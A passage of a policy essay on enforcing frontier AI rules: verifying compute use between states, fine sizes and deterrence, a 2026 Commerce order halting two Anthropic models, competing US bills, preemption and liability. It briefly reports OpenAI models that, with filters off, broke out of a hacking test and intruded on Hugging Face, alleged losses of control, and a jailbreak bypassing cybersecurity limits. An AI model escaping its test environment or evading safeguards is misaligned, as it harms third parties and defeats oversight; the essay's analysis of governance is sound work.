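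They could also repeat part of a recorded job in a data centre that both states trust, and compare the results. Repeating every job would cost too much, so they would take a sample, as an auditor does with a company's log of warnings. If 5% of records are false and they check 59, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. This assumes that the register contains many more than 59 records, that inspectors choose at random from all of them, and that they recognise every false record they examine. The table relaxes the last assumption and applies the same calculation to the country with a million chips. The 0.8% in the table is the share of records that would be false if every record covered the same amount of computing and only the records concealing a single banned run were false.

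| Share of records that are false | Inspectors recognise | Records examined | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All false records | 59 | 95% |
| 5% | Half of them | 59 | 78% |
| 0.8% | All false records | 59 | 38% |
| 0.8% | All false records | 375 | 95% |

Examining 375 records is still manageable. Interpreting a mismatch is harder, because honest registers also contain mistakes and one mismatch may not prove a violation. Baker and colleagues warn that sampling-based methods may not reliably distinguish small violations from statistical noise. An agreement should therefore specify what happens after a mismatch, such as a larger sample or a visit within a few days.

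### Testing the right model

If states agree to test their models for dangerous abilities, each will want to know that the others' results are genuine and that the tested model is the one in use. But the developer doesn't want to hand over the model, and the testers may not want to reveal their questions.

Some chips already offer a partial solution, a *trusted execution environment*. This is a sealed area that can run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. The chip could also confirm that the weights tested match those the company later deploys. But existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government, and an authentic result can still mislead if the test is poor.

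Testing companies' public products would avoid much of this difficulty, but it would miss any model that a government or company uses only internally. Inspectors would also learn little about how a model was trained.

### Six layers of evidence

To confirm that a state has not used large-scale computing to break the agreement, inspectors have to establish four things: that its declared models and their outputs came from the work it described, that those models have the required properties, that the known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large stock of chips is hidden elsewhere. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. No single method can establish all four things, so they propose six layers of verification.

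| Layer | What inspectors observe | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records the chip makes of its own work | Which code and models ran, in the most detail | Some features are common; chips secure enough for rival states are not |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Some versions could fit existing chips; devices and analysis need development |
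| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Could fit existing chips; technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Private reports from staff | Any violation that a willing employee knows about | Ready to use; effectiveness uncertain |
| Interviews | Employees' accounts and contradictions between them | Any violation that staff fail to conceal | Ready to use; effectiveness uncertain |
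| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and computer networks | Clues to any violation, including hidden sites | In use; other states may be unable to check the findings |

The layers can make up for each other's weaknesses. A power meter might show that a data centre used 10% more electricity than its declared jobs required, but not why. A network tap or an engineer could then reveal whether the cause was a faulty cooling system or an undeclared training run.

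Suppose three layers of verification each have a 60% chance of detecting a violation. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or about 6%. In practice, some layers would fail together. For example, a government that staffed a secret project only with people it trusted would make both whistleblowing and interviews less likely to reveal it.

Additional layers of verification also help little if they all cover the same sites. If inspectors have a 99% chance of catching a violation in a known data centre but a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, a state that wanted to cheat would hide the data centre, and the chance of detection would be 30%. A reliable count of the chips leaving factories may therefore increase confidence more than spending more on monitoring declared sites.

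The proposal's main weakness is that its three hardware layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around them until research makes substantial progress. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that most of the mechanisms they studied needed years of work, although one device that attaches to existing chips looked achievable in less than two years. In November 2026, Shih and colleagues still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and called for more research and testing. States that wanted an agreement soon would have to rely on visits, interviews, whistleblowers and their own spies.

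### Objections to verification

The hardware layers matter because the methods available now require states to reveal so much. An inspector walking through a data centre might learn how a company links its chips, and one who repeats a training job could learn how to build the model. AI companies' most valuable secrets are files that a thief could copy without anyone noticing, so a government may see an inspection as an opportunity for espionage. Sealed hardware and jointly guarded computers could let inspectors check a claim without seeing the data behind it. This addresses the concern well in principle, but few security agencies will trust the equipment until someone has built it and their own experts have failed to break it.

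Inspections could also give governments too much power over their own citizens and companies. A device that can report what a chip is doing might let officials monitor private users, and one that can switch the chip off might let them punish a critic. Baker and colleagues would therefore limit verification to very large computing projects, excluding consumer hardware and university clusters. They would also require several parties to approve any use of a verification mechanism that can also block a chip.

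That limit makes another problem worse. Developers are getting better at training one model across several data centres, so inspectors might have to watch sites with 5,000 chips or fewer. Tracking chips instead of buildings would help, but it would mean a longer list of sites and more intrusion.

Falling compute needs are harder to deal with. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 2.9 million chip-days now would take about 107,000 in three years. A developer could then do it in 100 days with just over 1,000 chips, fewer than the thousands that Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to oversee. They reply that the threshold should follow the frontier, where companies still use enormous amounts of compute. That works for supervising the leading developers, but an agreement based on counting chips could keep a given dangerous ability from everyone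 else for only a few years.

### Missiles and biological weapons

Some arms control agreements include inspections, and others do not. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of land-based missiles. They exchanged lists of their missiles and sites, and each sent inspectors to check the other's list and watch the missiles being destroyed. American inspectors were also stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, where they could X-ray large containers leaving the plant, and Soviet inspectors did similar work at a plant in Utah. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

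The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans an entire category of weapons but has no body to verify compliance. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious for years but had no right to visit the laboratory, and Russia's president admitted to the programme only in 1992.

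The comparison does not prove that inspections made the difference. Missiles are large and have few peaceful uses, while a laboratory that makes vaccines may own much of the equipment needed to make weapons. States later tried to negotiate inspections for the biological convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing secrets of its biodefence programme and its companies. AI companies could make the same argument.

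Inspectors can count AI chips roughly as they counted missiles, and a measurement at the data centre door could serve the same purpose as the X-ray at Votkinsk. Frontier models are more like microbes, because they are easy to copy and have both peaceful and harmful uses. An agreement about chips and large training runs is therefore much more likely to work than one about how people use a finished model.

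The missile treaty also shows that inspections have to last as long as the promise. Its inspections ended in 2001. The United States later relied on its own intelligence to accuse Russia of testing a banned missile, and left the treaty in 2019 after years of Russian denials.

### Who would do the inspecting

The usual model for an international inspection body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed a similar authority for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would be able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

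The IAEA has less power than that. As Baker and colleagues point out, it verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Governments can more easily accept inspectors who only report facts than inspectors who can shut a company down. States can also treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, so a government gains little by keeping inspectors out.

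Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the sites that Iraq had declared, while a secret nuclear weapons programme continued elsewhere. States then drew up stronger rules that gave inspectors more information and wider access. An AI agency that was limited to visiting the data centres on a government's list could miss secret work in the same way.

A worldwide agency would also take years to negotiate, and its staff would come from many countries that want to catch up in AI. The United States and China could start with a joint commission, as they have the most to check and the most to keep secret from other countries. They could exchange lists of data centres with more than, say, 50,000 advanced chips and let each other's inspectors count the chips at one site a year. The visits would not reveal what the models can do, but they would show whether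 each government will admit inspectors, and they would need only existing technology.

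## Penalties, powers to block a release, and liability

Inspectors and auditors can establish that a company broke a rule, but the company still comes out ahead if the breach earned more than the punishment costs. For a company that weighs the two purely in money, a penalty deters only if:

p × F > G

Here *p* is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the company, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the company gains from the breach.

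### How large a fine has to be

As an illustration, suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue skips a compulsory 30-day test and so brings 5% of that revenue forward by 30 days. Five per cent is $2.5 billion a year, so the gain is:

G = $2.5 billion × 30/365 ≈ $205 million

At a 50% chance of punishment, the penalty has to exceed about $411 million to deter the company. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if punishment were certain, because the breach earns about 200 times as much. A fine of 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion, would deter it if the chance of punishment exceeded about 14%.

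For many rules, 50% is optimistic. The authorities have to discover the breach, decide to act and win the case. If the chances of these three steps are 80%, 70% and 90%, *p* is about 50%. If nobody audits the company and the chance of discovery is 20%, *p* falls to about 13% and the penalty has to exceed $1.6 billion, which is more than even the 3% fine. A legislature that cannot agree on large fines can get some of the same effect by paying for better audits.

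This calculation overstates the gain by counting revenue instead of profit. At a 40% margin, the gain is $82 million and the necessary penalty is $164 million. But the calculation also ignores customers the company might take from rivals by launching first, and it assumes prompt punishment. If the company pays four years later and discounts future money at 10% a year, the necessary penalty rises from $411 million to about $602 million.

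Fines can also accumulate. If a court counted each day of the 30-day breach as a separate violation, a $1 million maximum would become $30 million, which is still far too little to deter the breach. Damage to a company's reputation may matter more. If exposure drove away customers worth 1% of revenue, or $500 million, a 50% chance of exposure would mean an expected loss of $250 million, which is more than the gain even without a fine. But customers can react only to breaches they hear about, and California keeps companies' incident notices confidential.

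Many companies obey the law without comparing the fine with what they would gain by breaking it, because their lawyers insist on it or their executives would be ashamed not to. Even a small fine can influence these companies by turning a promise into a legal duty. A small fine is least likely to work in a close race, when a month's lead is worth most.

### Fines in current laws

For the company in the illustration, the maximum fine ranges from nothing in Japan to $1.5 billion in the EU.

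| Law | Maximum fine | For the example company | Who enforces it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California:** SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | Attorney general, in court | January 2026 |
| **New York:** RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million to $3 million | Attorney general, in court | 1 January 2027 |
| **European Union:** AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion | European Commission | August 2026 |
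| **South Korea:** AI Basic Act | 30 million won | About $20,000 | Ministry of Science and ICT | January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines |
| **Japan:** AI Promotion Act | None | None | Government can investigate and give guidance | 2025 |

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as New York's law and requires annual audits from 2028, which should make Illinois officials more likely to discover a breach.

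Only the EU's fine is large enough on its own to deter the example company. The Commission can also fine a company that withholds documents or refuses access to a model, so a company can't safely hide a breach by refusing to cooperate. South Korea's fine is tiny by comparison. It applies to failures such as not telling users that they are dealing with AI or ignoring a government order to correct a problem.

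Enforcement has barely begun. By early December 2026, the Commission had been able to impose fines for four months, New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect, and South Korea was still in its grace period. That leaves California, where the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers is the clearest potential case under SB 53. If a court agreed with the complaint and treated each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

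### The 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models

An order to withdraw a model can cost a company far more than these state fines. The example company would lose about $6.8 million in revenue each day its model was off the market, so a week would cost it almost 50 times California's maximum fine. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. US officials have achieved a similar result with a law that Congress did not write for AI models.

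On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Its older models stayed available.

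Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without changing the rules for everyone else. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if the person is in California. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions.

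Anthropic said officials were worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that bypassed Fable's limits on cybersecurity tasks such as finding software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it. Rozenshtein judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

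The shutdown lasted 19 days. By the end of June the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners. De Mooy points out that hospitals, banks and universities that build on frontier models learned from the episode that the government could cut off an important supplier without warning, published criteria or a defined process for restoring access.

The order was enforceable, since a named department imposed it and it took effect within hours. But without a published standard, outsiders could not tell what Anthropic should have done differently, or whether another company's model with the same weakness would be treated the same way. Such an order is also a poor deterrent, because a company can avoid punishment only if it knows what conduct is punished. Rivals might reasonably have concluded that good relations with the Commerce Department would protect them better than stronger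 safeguards would.

The officials may still have been right about the danger. If attackers could have used Fable to find flaws in hospitals' or power companies' software, waiting for Congress to pass a law would have been reckless. Governments need some way to act quickly. The bills in Congress differ mainly in who could act and what they would have to prove.

### Who could block a model, and on what proof

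Three bills for regulating frontier AI were before Congress or in public draft by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have also made proposals. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators before Politico published it in October. OpenAI set out its plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

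| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what basis | Who tests models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan, revised) | Commerce Department | Danger, but with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Commerce Department, by withholding approval | Developer needs approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
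| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, draft) | Commerce secretary | Government safety standards; unacceptable danger | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay |
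| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | None; the developer decides after an evaluation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |

The two approaches differ mainly in how they handle uncertainty about a model's risk. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model would enable a cyberattack causing $5 billion in damage. Under a licensing system such as MONITOR's, the regulator could withhold approval until the developer produced better evidence, which would delay some safe models. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could release the model unless the government persuaded a judge that a 10% chance was a "foreseeable and imminent" risk, so some dangerous models would be released.

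The imminence requirement is particularly hard to meet before release. A model may be able to help design a weapon months before anyone uses it that way, and if its weights are public by then, an order to stop will achieve little. Anthropic's draft also covers only dangers from bioweapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control, so a grave risk of another kind would not qualify.

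Stanciuc reports that the draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that provisions like this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The government currently has more power over releases than Anthropic's draft would leave it, as the company learned from an order in June. Anthropic has an interest in preventing another such order. But having to go to court would also have made officials produce their evidence about the jailbreak, and American judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases.

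Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put existing ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that this reply missed the main complaint, which is that a company that circulates a bill is proposing its terms as a starting point, so legislators could take weak terms as the most that even a safety-minded company would accept.

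OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to have their models evaluated by CAISI before release, but CAISI could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded, so the penalty for releasing a model against CAISI's advice would be mostly reputational. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that in 2023, by contrast, OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models. The blueprint would also let a developer release its model if CAISI missed a statutory deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools allowed.

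The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most power. CAISI could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and require companies to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

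That emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the act's other measures would wait 18 months. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be 32 times as long by then. In the meantime, the secretary could halt a model without the government standards and resident evaluators that are supposed to inform the decision. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring the secretary to publish an interim standard before using the power, or within days of using it.

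The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would leave out most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. It lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. A regulator with the power to suspend frontier models might therefore be unable to suspend some of the most capable ones.

Other members of Congress have proposed separate powers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. If several of these bills passed, a company could face stop orders from two departments under different tests. Anthropic's wish for a single authority is reasonable as a way to avoid this, whatever the faults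 of the test it chose.

### Whether federal law should replace state law

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call *preemption*. AI companies generally want this for frontier safety, so that they can follow one set of rules. OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress adopt the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws, add a federal evaluator and then preempt state laws on the same risks.

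Federal proposals moved unevenly away from broad preemption during 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft Great American AI Act with three years of preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace all three state frontier laws. The two representatives' FRONTIER Act followed in July. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes that act's preemption as narrower, covering new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures while generally leaving states to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

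*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a draft that senators were negotiating in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Anthropic's October draft would have preempted some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, in wording the company later called "not precise enough". But none of the three bills under consideration in December would preempt stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift.

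Preempting state laws can be worthwhile if the federal rules are better. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the Great American AI Act, unlike the state laws, would have counted some events as critical safety incidents even if nobody had suffered harm. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance as written.

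Preemption would cost states the power to impose $1 million fines and the ability of their attorneys general to investigate companies that federal officials prefer to leave alone. If federal regulators have a 50% chance of punishing a breach and a state has an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one of them acts is 65%. Preemption would be worse if it started before federal enforcement was ready, because nobody would enforce anything in the meantime. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, would allow narrow preemption only once a federal framework met minimum conditions, including mandatory standards and independent checks.

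### Suing after the harm

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Lawmakers do not have to anticipate the particular danger, and damages, unlike a fixed fine, can grow with the harm. Under ordinary negligence law, a person who sues has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused them damage. Each of these can be hard to prove when the case involves a frontier model.

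The Hugging Face hack is an unusual test of liability because nobody told the models to attack the company, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* points out. Hacking crimes generally require that someone meant to gain access. Negligence doesn't require intent, so a civil case can depend on whether OpenAI should have expected models with their filters off to break out of a hacking test.

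California alleged more than 80 losses of control in its November suit. If some of them happened before the hack, they would help the state argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the hack. The state is asking the court to order changes at the company. An order that spelled out how OpenAI must isolate its tests would be much more specific than anything in the White House accord, and a judge could punish the company for disobeying it. But it would bind only OpenAI, and the company may win or settle before the court issues any order.

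Hugging Face, the victim of the hack, has so far made demands of OpenAI but not filed a lawsuit, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the full record of what its models did and to commit $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI could refuse both demands without breaking any law, although the sum is 100 times the largest fine for a violation of SB 53. Alabama's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI over the hack, according to ThreatCluster's *Alabama AG Investigates OpenAI Over Hugging Face Breach* (2026), so state officials can put pressure on a company even when the victim does not sue.

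Courts are also considering cases about what people do with AI products. In April 2026 the law firm Edelson (2026) filed seven suits against OpenAI and Sam Altman over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died. The claims include negligence, product liability, and aiding and abetting. Edelson acknowledged in May that courts were still deciding the threshold legal questions in such suits.

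Legislators could answer some of those questions themselves. After California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024, state bills shifted from liability towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The SAFE AI Act would reverse that shift by holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under such a law, Hugging Face would have had a much simpler claim. OpenAI's blueprint also supports liability for severe harms without "blanket safe harbors" (general immunity for companies that follow the rules). However, the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the blueprint states this as a single principle and leaves others to work out a usable standard.

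Even a clear liability rule gives companies too little reason to prevent the worst disasters. Suppose a release carries a 0.1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, and the company is worth $500 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $500 million. It would rationally refuse to spend $1 billion on safeguards that removed the risk, even though they would prevent $2 billion in expected harm. Regulators therefore need powers to act before such a disaster happens, while lawsuits are better suited to smaller, more frequent harms.

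### Using the government's own purchases

Governments can also refuse to buy from companies that break their commitments. OpenAI's blueprint would stop federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation, and from buying products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work. If federal contracts brought in 2% of the example company's revenue, losing them for a year would cost it $1 billion, almost five times its gain from skipping the test.

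Officials can write such conditions into new contracts much faster than Congress can pass a law. But the conditions have no effect on a developer that sells nothing to the government. Like fines, they also need a published standard, because otherwise an official could cancel a contract over a political quarrel and call it a safety decision.

### Objections to hard enforcement

Critics worry that strict rules would protect the largest companies from competition. A legal department that costs $20 million a year is a trivial expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up. Legislators can respond with size thresholds. The July FRONTIER text reserves many duties for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and has a further tier for those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion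 in AI spending. Fines based on revenue also affect companies more evenly, since a flat $1 million fine takes 100 times as large a share of revenue from a company with $500 million as from one with $50 billion. Licensing is harder to defend on this point, because a newcomer that has to wait for approval may run out of money.

Regulators will also make mistakes. Suppose companies submit 40 models in a year, two of them dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. On average, it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones, so if regulators block every flagged model, about two-thirds of the blocked models will be safe. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with compulsory disclosure, because detailed rules cannot keep up with AI.

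This uncertainty is a good reason to make a first stop order temporary. If officials held the flagged models for a second, independent test with the same error rates, they would block about 1.6 dangerous models and 0.4 safe ones. They would also miss slightly more dangerous models, and both tests may miss the same problems. The objection has little force against heavy fines for lying to a regulator or failing to file a report, because deciding whether a company did either doesn't require predicting what a model will do.

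Strict enforcement could also help Chinese developers if it slowed only American ones. A limit on training or internal use would raise that problem, but fines for concealing incidents would not, since a company can report an escape and continue its research. The Commerce Department's order damaged America's position abroad more directly than a fine would have, because it took two leading American models away from every foreign customer at once.

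The hardest objection to answer is that a power to block releases could be misused politically, since a company with friends in government could try to have a rival's product halted. Refusing to legislate does not remove this danger, because officials used export controls in June without any new law. ARI argues that the consequences of breaking the rules must not depend on "political whims".

Congress could combine the speed of the SAFE AI Act's emergency order with the court hearing in Anthropic's draft. The commerce secretary could halt a model for 14 days by citing a published standard and giving the company written reasons. The order would then lapse unless a judge found that the model probably failed the standard. The judge could review classified evidence in private. A mistaken 14-day halt would cost the example company about $96 million. Congress would also have to make this the only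 way to halt a model on safety grounds, or officials who expected to lose in court could go back to export controls.
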